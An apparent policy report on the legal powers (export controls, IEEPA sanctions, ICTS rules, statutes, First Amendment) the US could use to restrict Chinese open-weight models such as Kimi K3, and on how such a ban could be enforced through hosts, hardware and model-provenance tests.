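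The listing does restrict what Americans can send to Z.ai. An aerospace engineer who pastes unpublished design data into Z.ai's API has sent American technology to a listed company in China and may have broken the law. A shopkeeper who asks the same API for an advertising slogan has probably sent nothing that the rules control. If the engineer's company runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the design data isn't sent to Z.ai and no export takes place.

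A listing would create a similar problem for an American host of Kimi K3. Paying Moonshot its licence fees would not be an export of goods or technology. But the host would need an export licence to send Moonshot, for example, unpublished code that made K3 run faster on Nvidia's chips. Lawyers would have to check every exchange between the two companies' engineers.

A listing also makes it harder for a lab to buy American chips, which could slow its next model. Z.ai still released GLM-5.3 after the company was listed. Without the listing, the model might have been better or come out earlier, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

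Another export control, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, including models trained abroad in data centres built around American AI chips. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded by the Trump administration in May 2025. But National Law Review explains that officials only announced they would stop enforcing it, and that its text was still in the federal code in July 2026. Commerce could therefore revive it quickly. It would be of little use against Kimi or GLM, though, because it did not apply to published weights and, like the Entity List, controlled exports rather than what Americans could receive.

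In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order treated access to a hosted model as an export, a theory that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls novel.

### Sanctions under IEEPA

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) covers imports and transactions inside the United States as well as exports. To use it, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declare a national emergency. He may then prohibit the use or import of any property in which a foreign national has an interest, along with transactions involving it. Each new threat requires a new declaration. These requirements are easy to meet in practice. Presidents have declared dozens of emergencies that are still in force, the oldest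 from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

Treasury's most severe ordinary sanction is blocking. OFAC adds a company to a public list, which freezes its property in the United States and bars Americans from doing business with it. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, Americans could not use its API, even for free, and large hosts would have to end their licence agreements with Moonshot. The maximum penalty for a wilful violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so most companies would probably stop dealing with it at once.

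It is much less certain that blocking Moonshot would also make it illegal for the bank to keep running its downloaded copy of K3. The government could argue that Moonshot still has an interest in the weights because it licenses them, sets conditions on their use and collects fees from large hosts, so the bank uses a blocked company's property every time it runs the model. The bank could answer that it owes Moonshot nothing and sends it nothing, and that Moonshot can't take the file back or switch it off. It could also question whether anyone owns a copyright in numbers that an automated training process produced, which American courts have not settled.

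The closest precedent concerns Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide who made them. Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, including the code that carried out the mixing. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that IEEPA did not cover code that nobody could own, change or stop, because such code was not a foreign national's property. Treasury lifted the sanctions a few months later.

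Kimi K3 is different because Moonshot's licence reserves rights that the company can enforce and charge for. GLM-5.2 is closer to Tornado Cash, since its MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. A court might therefore let Treasury restrict downloaded copies of K3 but not of GLM-5.2, although both pose the same sort of risk. A developer could also weaken the government's case by giving up its remaining rights in the weights.

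### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA contains an exception that could protect downloading weights even from a blocked company. The Berman amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the president from using the act to restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials". Great Lakes Customs Law's *Trump Tariff Exemption* quotes the statute's list of examples, which includes publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds, and calls the exemption a "hard limit" on the president's authority. Congress wanted Americans to be able to read Cuban books and watch Iranian films regardless of relations with those countries.

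Congress probably didn't have model weights in mind in 1994, when it wrote the current list of informational materials exempt from IEEPA. Weights might still qualify, because the list gives only examples and the exemption applies in any format. A set of weights is a file of numbers, and the list includes CD-ROMs, which people commonly used to distribute software. Courts have also read the exemption broadly. When Trump tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA in 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the bans before they took effect, partly because the app carried films, photographs and other informational materials.

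The counterargument is that K3's weights, unlike a film, convey nothing to a person until a computer runs them. The Justice Department adopted this distinction in its rules on selling Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries. Its definition, in the eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, covers only "expressive material" and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". Weights would probably not qualify. But the Justice Department wrote those rules for a data programme, and an agency cannot narrow a limit that Congress placed on the president. One of Treasury's definitions, in CustomsMobile's *Information or informational materials*, repeats the statute's list without requiring the material to be expressive.

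Even a court that read the exemption broadly would probably not extend it to Moonshot's API. The Justice Department's definition excludes anything not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal, and Treasury has long taken the same view in its sanctions programmes. K3's published weights already exist, but the API generates each answer only after the customer asks a question. The same reasoning would exclude a model that Moonshot agreed to fine-tune for an American client.

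An American lawsuit over the June order against Anthropic could have helped clarify this. Harvard Law Review notes that the company that sued, Legion Legaltech, argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. Published weights that Americans want to download are a better candidate for protection than Fable, a closed American model that foreigners wanted to use, because the weights are finished and anyone can copy them.

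I think the API customer has almost no defence under the exemption, a host with a Moonshot contract has a weak one, and the bank has a respectable argument that no court has tested.

### Does the Supreme Court's tariff ruling matter?

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the act. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that Congress uses words such as "duty" when it means to delegate the power to tax.

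The ruling does little to protect Chinese models from a ban. Roberts contrasted tariffs with actions the act allows presidents to take, including blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. A ban on dealings with Moonshot would be a prohibition, and the act itself uses the word "prohibit". The ruling would matter more if the administration tried to impose a levy on Chinese models instead of banning them.

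One part of Roberts's opinion could still help a challenger. He argued that under the major questions doctrine, courts should expect clear wording from Congress before accepting that it has given the president a power of great economic and political importance. He refused to make an exception for emergency laws. An order forbidding Americans to run software they already had and had not bought would be a large and unfamiliar use of IEEPA, so a judge might require clearer wording than the act contains.

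But only two other justices, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, joined that part. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Roberts also stressed that tariffs belong to Congress's power to tax, whereas presidents have used IEEPA for decades to forbid dealings with foreigners. Del Terzo (2026) suggests in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that the decision may reshape presidential authority well beyond trade, and that the doctrine's future is unsettled. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's recent rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. That seems right for a ban on downloaded copies but too pessimistic for sanctions on a company's services.

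### The ICTS rules

The Commerce Department's ICTS rules cover foreign technology that Americans use, so they fit Chinese models better than export controls do. The rules rest on a 2019 executive order in which Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information technology. Harvard Law Review calls that order ill-suited to restricting Anthropic's models because it was "designed to target imports, not exports", but Chinese models are imports.

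Commerce can act against a single supplier or a whole class of products. In a case against one supplier, officials first decide whether a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction designed, developed or supplied the technology. China is on the list of adversaries, so Moonshot would qualify because it is based in Beijing. Officials then assess whether the technology poses an undue risk to American networks or critical infrastructure, or an unacceptable risk to national security. After consulting other agencies, Commerce issues an initial determination. The company has 30 days to respond and can propose safeguards. Commerce's final determination may allow dealings in the technology, allow them with conditions or prohibit them.

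Commerce covers a class of products by writing a regulation and asking the public for comments. The 2025 draft rules on Chinese open-source models that Axios described would presumably have taken this form.

#### The Kaspersky precedent

Commerce first used the procedure against a single supplier in June 2024, when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky could not sign new American customers from 20 July and had to stop sending updates to existing ones from 29 September. Other companies could no longer resell its software or build it into their own products. The investigation had been under way since at least 2022.

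The government argued that Russia could force Kaspersky to help it, that antivirus software has deep access to a computer, and that Kaspersky could use an update to install malicious code or withhold an update that a customer needed. It never had to show in public that Kaspersky had spied on Americans through its software. Moonshot is subject to similar Chinese laws, so Commerce could make the first argument about Kimi almost unchanged. The other two apply to Kimi's app and API but not to a downloaded copy, which Moonshot cannot reach or update. For downloads, Commerce would have to argue that the weights may already contain something harmful, such as a backdoor, and CAISI has not reported finding one.

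Commerce also let existing users legally keep Kaspersky's software, though it urged them to replace it. It could be lenient because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. K3's weights, however, would work as well in two years as they do now. An order modelled on the Kaspersky ban would shut down the API and hosting by American companies, but the bank's copy would keep running.

#### Is a free download a transaction?

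Under the ICTS rules, a "transaction" includes acquiring, importing, transferring, installing, dealing in or using a technology, even if nobody pays for it. Downloading K3 from Hugging Face is an acquisition, loading it onto a server is an installation, and asking it a question is a use. The rules explicitly cover artificial intelligence.

A ban on the bank's use would therefore fit the wording of the rules. But the 2019 order relies on IEEPA, so the rules can only reach property in which a foreigner has an interest, and they cannot restrict informational materials. The bank could make every argument against Commerce that it could make against Treasury's sanctions. Kaspersky withdrew from the American market instead of fighting the order against it to a judgment, so the case did not settle how far these powers extend.

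Commerce has also been reluctant to ban free software. Its January 2025 rule against Chinese software in internet-connected cars exempts open-source programs if all of their source code is available for anyone to read, change and share. Chinese open-weight models might not qualify, since nobody can read weights the way they read source code. Still, the exemption shows that officials distinguished between buying a product from a Chinese supplier and using code that anyone can inspect and copy.

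Derivative models, such as the one Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, would be even harder to restrict. The Atlantic Council asks what a ban would mean for a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or for a derivative later hosted in Europe. Commerce could treat any model containing Chinese-trained weights as Chinese technology. Otherwise, anyone could evade the ban by briefly fine-tuning K3 and renaming it. But the more an American company had changed the model, the harder it would be to show that Moonshot still had an interest in it.

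### What a new statute could do

Congress could remove most of these doubts by passing a law that names the models and bans their use. IEEPA's exemptions limit the president's emergency powers but would not prevent Congress from passing such a law.

Congress already did something similar for TikTok. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating apps controlled by a foreign adversary. It names TikTok and its owner ByteDance, and lets the president designate other apps after giving public notice if he determines that they pose a significant threat to national security. To be designated, an app's operator must have more than a million monthly users and let them generate, share and view content. DeepSeek's chatbot has enough users, but whether it fits the rest of the definition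 is debatable, because people mostly read its answers alone. The law covers apps and the companies that distribute or host them, so it would not stop a bank from running a model's weights on its own server.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, proposed a far wider law on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, exports of American AI to China, and much joint research and investment. Violating the import ban would have carried the same penalties as violating export-control law, which for wilful violators are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so news reports warned that people could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek.

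That reading was plausible, but the bill, which has not become law, left much unclear. It punished importing a model but not using one, so someone who had downloaded R1 before the law took effect would apparently have been safe. It also did not specify who imports a model when a Chinese company uploads it to Hugging Face and an American downloads it from a server in Virginia. The appeals court in the *ClearCorrect* case had already struggled with the idea of importing data. The phrase "technology or intellectual property" might also have covered Chinese research papers as well as models, which would have made the bill much easier to attack as a restriction on speech.

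A better-drafted bill could define open-weight and derivative models, specify whether it applied to copies already downloaded, and punish companies instead of individuals, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech from Congress and the president. Moonshot could not rely on it, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The challengers would be Americans, such as a startup that wants to publish a model derived from K3 or a researcher who wants to study its weights. Their right to receive ideas from abroad is well established. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing.

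What is unclear is whether downloading weights counts as receiving ideas.

#### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, and discuss it with other researchers. Posting the code online counted as exporting it, so he needed the government's permission. He sued, and a federal court in California agreed that source code was speech.

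An appeals court upheld that decision in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. But the judges stressed that they were not calling all software speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its export rules before the court issued a new opinion. As a result, *Bernstein* does not bind any court, though it is influential. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

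Mark and Scher (2025) conclude from these cases in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They point to the difference between source code and object code, the version of a program that a computer executes and people can hardly read. An article in Lawfare makes the same argument more bluntly, saying that weights work "solely as machine-readable instructions". People don't read the 1.56 terabytes of numbers in K3 to learn what Moonshot's engineers think.

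*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite side. It starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company exercises editorial judgement when it decides which posts to show. A developer makes comparable choices when it trains a model to prefer some answers to others. Researchers also learn from weights by examining them, as the Anthropic team did when it looked for signs of a backdoor inside its own models. And people use language models to write and to find things out, so banning the weights would affect speech even if they are only a tool. The First Amendment would likewise apply to a law against printing presses, even though a press is a machine.

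The courts may settle somewhere between the two. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A judge who followed *Corley* would let the government restrict K3 for what it can do to a computer network, but would be suspicious of a restriction based on its answers about Taiwan. Because it is uncertain whether courts will treat weights as speech, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises lawmakers to build free-speech safeguards into any licensing scheme.

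#### TikTok v. Garland

The government's best precedent is the more recent *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, then considered how strictly to examine the law. A law that restricts speech because of its message must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the government usually loses under that test. If the law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message, it only has to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

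The Court applied the easier test because Congress had wanted to stop China from collecting the data of 170 million Americans, regardless of which videos they watched. It deferred to Congress's prediction that China might demand the data, even without proof that it had done so. It also noted that, under the law, a sale of TikTok would have ended the ban.

This reasoning would probably support a ban on Kimi's app and API. Both send Americans' data to Moonshot, a company that Chinese law can compel to share it. Moonshot has fewer American users than TikTok, but people may share more revealing information with a chatbot than with a video app.

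The bank's copy sends nothing to China, so the government couldn't defend a ban on downloads with the data-collection argument that persuaded the justices. Its safest alternative would be to cite backdoors and insecure code, which concern what a model does rather than the views in its output. Relying on propaganda would be the riskiest. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what TikTok's users saw, but the Court upheld the law without relying on that argument. Gorsuch wrote separately that one person's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". If officials justified a ban by citing CAISI's findings on Communist Party talking points, courts would be more likely to apply the stricter test.

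The ban would also have to be reasonably well matched to the risk. A challenger would argue that, without a general ban, the government could test models for flaws, warn companies about those flaws, or keep the models out of power stations and banks' payment systems. Under the TikTok decision, the government need not choose the least restrictive option. But Congress passed the TikTok law after officials had spent years investigating the company and negotiating with it. An executive order issued a few weeks after K3's launch would have had a much thinner record to support it. Secret evidence might not make up for that, since the justices decided the TikTok case on the public record alone.

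They also called their holding narrow and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration. Earlier, in September 2020, a federal judge in California blocked Trump's ban on the Chinese messaging app WeChat on First Amendment grounds, because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for it and the government had shown little evidence that a complete ban was needed. Users of Chinese models would find it harder to argue that they have no substitute, since they can switch to American models.

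### Ranking the powers

A new statute would have the greatest reach, followed by the ICTS rules, blocking sanctions, the TikTok law and the Entity List. The powers with greater reach generally carry more legal risk. The government could add Moonshot to the Entity List with little risk of losing in court, but this would hardly affect Americans' use of K3. Blocking sanctions and ICTS rules are fairly safe legally when applied to a Chinese company's services, but risky when applied to copies that Americans already have. A statute would be the least risky way to attempt a ban on downloads because it would avoid the disputes over IEEPA, but it would still be legally risky.

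| Power | Chinese app or API | American hosting | Downloaded copies | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Congress bans use | Low for apps and APIs; substantial for downloads |
| ICTS rules | Yes | Yes | Only if Commerce bans use | Low for apps and APIs; moderate for hosting; high for downloads |
| Blocking sanctions under IEEPA | Yes | Yes, if the host has a contract with the developer; otherwise disputed | Disputed | Low for direct dealings; high for downloads |
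| Designation under the TikTok law | Possibly the app | No | No | Moderate, because a chatbot may not fit the definition |
| Entity List | Only what Americans send to the developer | Only what the host sends to the developer | No | Low |

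## Could a ban on downloadable weights be enforced?

Even a ban that survived in court would have to control files that anyone can copy. Tom's Hardware wrote in July that downloadable weights could make an outright ban "nearly impossible to enforce". That is right for small models and for copies that people keep to themselves, but it overstates the difficulty of enforcing a ban on Kimi K3. That model needs so much hardware that most of its American users probably depend on companies within the US government's reach.

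### Why nobody can recall published weights

Moonshot published K3's weights a week after Axios reported on a possible ban. At least one American host already had them so it could prepare for the release, according to Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now*.

Copies spread quickly. One user's complete copy of the Moonshot AI files on Hugging Face is dated 27 July, the day of the release. NVIDIA (2026) published a converted version on 14 August. Another version, for Huawei's Ascend chips, is on ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing website run by Alibaba. Deleting Moonshot's own page would remove none of these. The model fits on a two-terabyte portable drive, and downloading it over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours.

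Moonshot has no control over downloaded copies, and regulators would struggle to detect one running in a data centre with no internet connection, as Tom's Hardware points out. The software needed to run the weights is also easy to get. For example, vLLM, a free program for running models, supported K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the day of its release.

The government would not have gained much by acting in the week before publication. It could have tried to stop American hosts from accepting the files and Hugging Face from publishing them, but Moonshot could still have put them on ModelScope. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only if they target the right chokepoints. The same is true of a ban on use, and for K3 the best chokepoint is the hardware.

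### How much hardware K3 needs

Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters as 4-bit numbers. If it stored all of them that way, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual files total 1.56 terabytes, partly because Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at 16 bits.

A model can answer at a useful speed only if its weights are in the fast memory of the chips that run it. The table uses figures from Spheron, which rents out chips, for three kinds of Nvidia hardware.

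| Chips | Total memory | Room for K3's 1,561 GB? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | No, 25 GB short |
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes, with 743 GB to spare |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | Yes, with about 1,000 GB to spare |

The chips need the spare memory to hold the text they are working on. vLLM's guide to running Moonshot AI's K3 lists eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or eight comparable AMD chips, as the minimum, and recommends several machines for a real service. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for that purpose, according to Northflank, a cloud company. A business can therefore run K3 for its own staff on a single top-end server, but a host with many customers needs a small data centre.

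A hobbyist might be able to run K3 on less hardware. Willison (2025) relayed a developer's report that an earlier Kimi model, with one trillion parameters, ran at a usable speed on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each. K3 would need about four of these Macs and would run more slowly, because it uses about three times as many parameters for each token. People can shrink the files by storing the parameters less precisely, but this usually makes the model's output worse.

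A ban on small Chinese models would be nearly impossible to enforce against individuals, because people could share the models as easily as they share films. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which an ordinary laptop can hold, and the smallest Qwen models are under a tenth of that size.

### Where the government could apply pressure

Few K3 users own a suitable server, so most have to buy access from a host or rent chips from a cloud company.

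Hosts are the easiest to control because they have to advertise. An official could look up which companies sell K3 and order the American ones to stop. Most of the seven providers that offered it through OpenRouter on the first day charged the same as Moonshot, Willison noted, so American customers had little financial reason to look abroad. A ban would give them a reason to, and new foreign hosts could appear quickly. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a small host served K3 on the day of its release without a deal with Moonshot.

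A ban would be harder to enforce through cloud companies. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, invites customers to upload their own copy of K3's weights and run it on rented chips. CoreWeave could withdraw that offer, but a customer could then upload the same files under another name. To catch this, CoreWeave would have to inspect its customers' private files, which many would resent. The amount of hardware a customer rents would be a weak clue, because other large models need just as much.

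Hugging Face is an American company, so it would probably remove the weights if the law required it. People who wanted the next Kimi model could still get it from ModelScope, though less conveniently. Unlike China, the United States has no national system for blocking foreign websites, and people could get around a block with a VPN, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Tom's Hardware expects restrictions on payments and app stores to work better against people who use a Chinese company's own service. It adds that an American company could run a model through a foreign subsidiary, though cloud companies' identity checks and the reach of US law would make this risky.

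The government would not have to detect every copy by technical means. It could also request documents and briefings, which is how the House committees learned which models Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash used. A large company hiding an illegal model would need every engineer who worked with it to keep quiet. Political pressure can push companies away from Chinese models even without a ban. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint reported in November.

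### How outsiders found Kimi inside Composer 2

Cursor also shows how hard it can be to tell that a product contains a Chinese model. When it launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, its announcement did not mention that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a program that made it readable. The company's internal name for the model included "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, the kind of training Cursor had added.

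A Cursor executive confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger said the company should have disclosed it from the start. Cursor had a commercial licence to use the model through Fireworks AI, an American host, so it had no legal reason to hide the connection. In April, the House committees opened their investigation with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb. The Anysphere letter focused on Composer 2, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026).

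Fynn was lucky that this way of reading the traffic worked, because the previous version of Composer had blocked it and Cursor quickly blocked it again. If Cursor had simply given the model a different internal name, Fynn would have learned nothing from it. A company breaking the law would have much more reason to take such precautions.

A ban that exempted heavily modified derivatives would be easy to evade. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest into its own training. If a ban covered only models with more than, say, half their computing from China, it would not apply to Composer 2, and other companies could avoid it by training their models for longer. Officials would have to rely on each company's own figures. A rule that covered every model derived from Chinese weights would be simpler to write, but someone would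 have to trace where each model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned that people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so even a company that wants to comply may not know what it is using.

### Testing where a model came from

The simplest test uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Identical files give the same hash, and changing a single number in a file changes its hash. Hugging Face could use hashes to find every exact copy of K3 on its site, but anyone can evade the test by making a trivial change. Hashes would also miss NVIDIA's converted version, because its files are different, even though it scores almost the same as the original (92.8% against 93.2% on one science test).

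#### Comparing the weights

An investigator who has both models' weights can do much better. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measure the overall size of the weights in each layer by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a profile of how the size changes from the first layer to the last. Fine-tuning barely changes the profile. Across more than 110 pairs of models, those that shared a base had clearly more similar profiles than those trained independently.

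This shows that two models are related, but not which came first. The order could matter if a Chinese company had started from American weights. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works out the order using a third model from the same family. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent have usually changed in different ways, so they lie in different directions from the parent. From one child, the parent and the other child lie in more similar directions. Using this difference, the method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of cases.

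Some older tests are much less trustworthy. They compare the activity inside two models as both read the same text, and can find a resemblance where there is none. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, gave a widely used similarity measure two sets of random numbers, and it scored them 0.976 out of 1. A corrected version fixed that problem but still rated one small Qwen model as closer to an unrelated model than to its own chat version. Tang and colleagues instead track how the activity changes from layer to layer, and report that their test still works after fine-tuning, merging with other models and deliberate attempts at disguise. *SELF* (2025), a method based only on weights, also recognised pruned or merged models.

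These results may be too optimistic for a case like Composer 2. Many of the models studied are small, and most of the derivatives probably had only light further training. Cursor used about three times as much computing on its own training as had gone into the Kimi base.

#### Comparing the answers

Outsiders usually can't get the weights of a commercial product, so they have to judge the product by its answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes such tests as much less reliable than tests on the weights.

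One of the best tests comes from *Stemma*, a paper by Oxford researchers (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026). It puts 40 multiple-choice questions to the suspect model, chosen because the original model consistently gets them wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. Shared wrong answers are better evidence that two models are related than shared right ones, because any good model may get a question right. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models, the test identified 87.8% of the related ones. Four older tests identified between 7% and 19%.

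One of those older tests caught only 19% of related pairs in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, but it caught 146 of 160 (91%) when Li and colleagues ran it on their own collection of models, with one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. The studies used different models, but the format of the questions also seems to matter a great deal. The older tests did especially badly when the researchers gave the original model plain text but questioned the suspect model in a chat format, which is a likely situation for a regulator testing a product.

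Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a regulator tested 10,000 products for descent from Kimi K2.5, and 500 of them were descended from it. At the Oxford test's error rates, the regulator would catch 439 of the 500 and miss 61. It would also wrongly flag 95 others, so more than one accusation in six would be false. Testing the same products against other Chinese models would add more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their test as the only basis for enforcement, and they did not test it against companies that try to evade it.

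Other researchers have found ways to limit false accusations. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a test that allows for models with several ancestors. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the test identified both 96% of the time and returned 2.1 candidates on average. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test with a mathematical guarantee on false positives, but it requires the order of the original model's training examples. Moonshot would have to supply that order, and it has little reason to help enforce a ban on its own models.

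Comparing weights would not be enough to enforce a ban that also covered distillation, because the comparison could miss a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers.

### An AI bill of materials

A rule could instead require companies to declare what their products contain. The House committees put one group of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". One way to make the declaration would be an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components in a product. Software companies already make similar lists of the code in their programs, so that customers can check whether a newly found flaw affects them.

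For Composer 2, the list might include the base model (Kimi K2.5), its developer (Moonshot), the hashes of the original files, and a description of Cursor's further training. A company that built Composer 2 into its own product would copy these entries into its own list. A bank buying that product could then see from the list, without running any tests, that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model.

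Some developers already disclose this voluntarily. NVIDIA's page for its converted K3 names Moonshot's original as the base model, and Li and colleagues used such entries to build the family trees for their study. But people can leave the entry blank or fill it in incorrectly. Making the entry compulsory would not stop a company from lying, but it would let the government punish an embarrassing omission like Cursor's as a false statement. Officials could then save the tests for spot checks and suspicious cases, and ask for the weights when the answers were inconclusive.

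A bill of materials would work best for companies that sell to other businesses, because their customers would ask for it. It would do little about people who build something for themselves, or about foreign companies that don't sell to Americans.

### One ban, five users

Suppose Congress banned the use, hosting and distribution of Chinese models and their derivatives in the United States, with heavy fines, and the courts upheld the law.

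**A bank with its own copy of K3** could keep running the model without any outsider noticing. But it has auditors, government examiners and employees who might report it, and it would risk a heavy fine to save money on computing, so it would almost certainly delete the model. Its harder problem would be unknowingly using a supplier's product that contained a model derived from a Chinese one.

A start-up that uses K3 through an American host would have to find a replacement whether or not it wanted to obey the ban, because the host would stop offering the model. Most of these start-ups would probably switch to an American model, and a few would look for a host abroad.

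**A start-up could use a foreign host.** A host in Singapore, for example, could keep serving K3 if it had no American business to protect. The start-up would be breaking the law, but the government would have trouble finding out. The government could order OpenRouter to drop the host and card companies to refuse payments to it, but the start-up might still find another way to pay. Whether the start-up took the risk would probably depend more on its plans than on these measures. A three-person company might take it, but one that wanted to sell software to banks, raise money or find a buyer would have to answer questions about its models.

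Nobody is likely to find a small Qwen model downloaded to a researcher's laptop. K3 is harder to use in secret because it needs a university's servers or rented chips, and a university would probably forbid it. Researchers also have to name the models they study when they publish. Without an exemption, the ban would therefore stop much of the open research on Chinese models, including the search for backdoors.

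The ban would hardly affect a criminal abroad, who can download the weights from ModelScope and rent chips outside the United States, or pay a foreign host to run the model.

How American use divides among the first four groups is unknown, so the split in the table is a guess, measured in tokens. Most of the use is assigned to companies with their own copies and to customers of American hosts, because the founders in the Y Combinator survey mostly ran open-weight models in those two ways. The third column, which shows how much of each group's use a well-enforced ban would end, is also a guess.

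| Group | Share of American use | Part of that use the ban would end | Reduction in total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with their own copies | 40% | 90% | 36 points |
| Customers of American hosts | 40% | 90% | 36 points |
| Customers of foreign hosts, including Chinese developers | 15% | 50% | 7.5 points |
| Researchers and hobbyists with copies | 5% | 20% | 1 point |
| Total | 100% | | About 80 points |

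On these guesses, the ban would end about four fifths of American use. If a quarter of the American hosts' customers switched to hosts abroad, instead of a tenth, the ban would end about three quarters. It would look less effective if measured by people instead of tokens, because hobbyists who run small models on laptops use few tokens and are very hard to catch.

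## Who argued for and against restrictions?

Few people argued publicly for a complete ban on Chinese models in July 2026. Most of the dispute was about narrower measures and which companies would profit from them. A senior White House official told WIRED that the argument had "ten sides" rather than two.

### The case for restriction

Some supporters of restrictions argued on security grounds. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in April that the Chinese models behind Airbnb's and Cursor's products "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" that endanger Americans' data.

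Others worried that depending on Chinese models would be a problem even if the models had no flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told colleagues that the United States and its allies had to develop their own open-weight models faster or lose the AI race to China, according to WIRED. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, is a precedent. Small American phone companies bought its equipment because it was cheap. The government later judged the equipment a security risk, and Congress provided about $5 billion to help the companies replace it. If Chinese models follow the same path, discouraging their use now would cost less than removing them from thousands of products later.

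The comparison is only partly convincing. Companies can replace a model without removing equipment from masts, and DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. The dependence is on future models. If American companies came to rely on a new Chinese release every few weeks, Beijing could hurt them by telling its labs to stop publishing weights. The companies would keep the old weights, but these would fall further behind every month.

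Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who helped write the administration's AI plan before joining the company, made an economic argument against open weights on X the day after K3's launch. Ball thought K3 was a very good model and doubted that distillation could explain its performance, according to an extract in BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*. This worried him because a frontier lab spends billions of dollars on training and recovers the money by charging for access. If customers can get something nearly as good from free weights, investors may stop funding new models, and eventually only governments would fund them. Ball called this "full AI communism". OpenAI said his comments did not reflect its official position.

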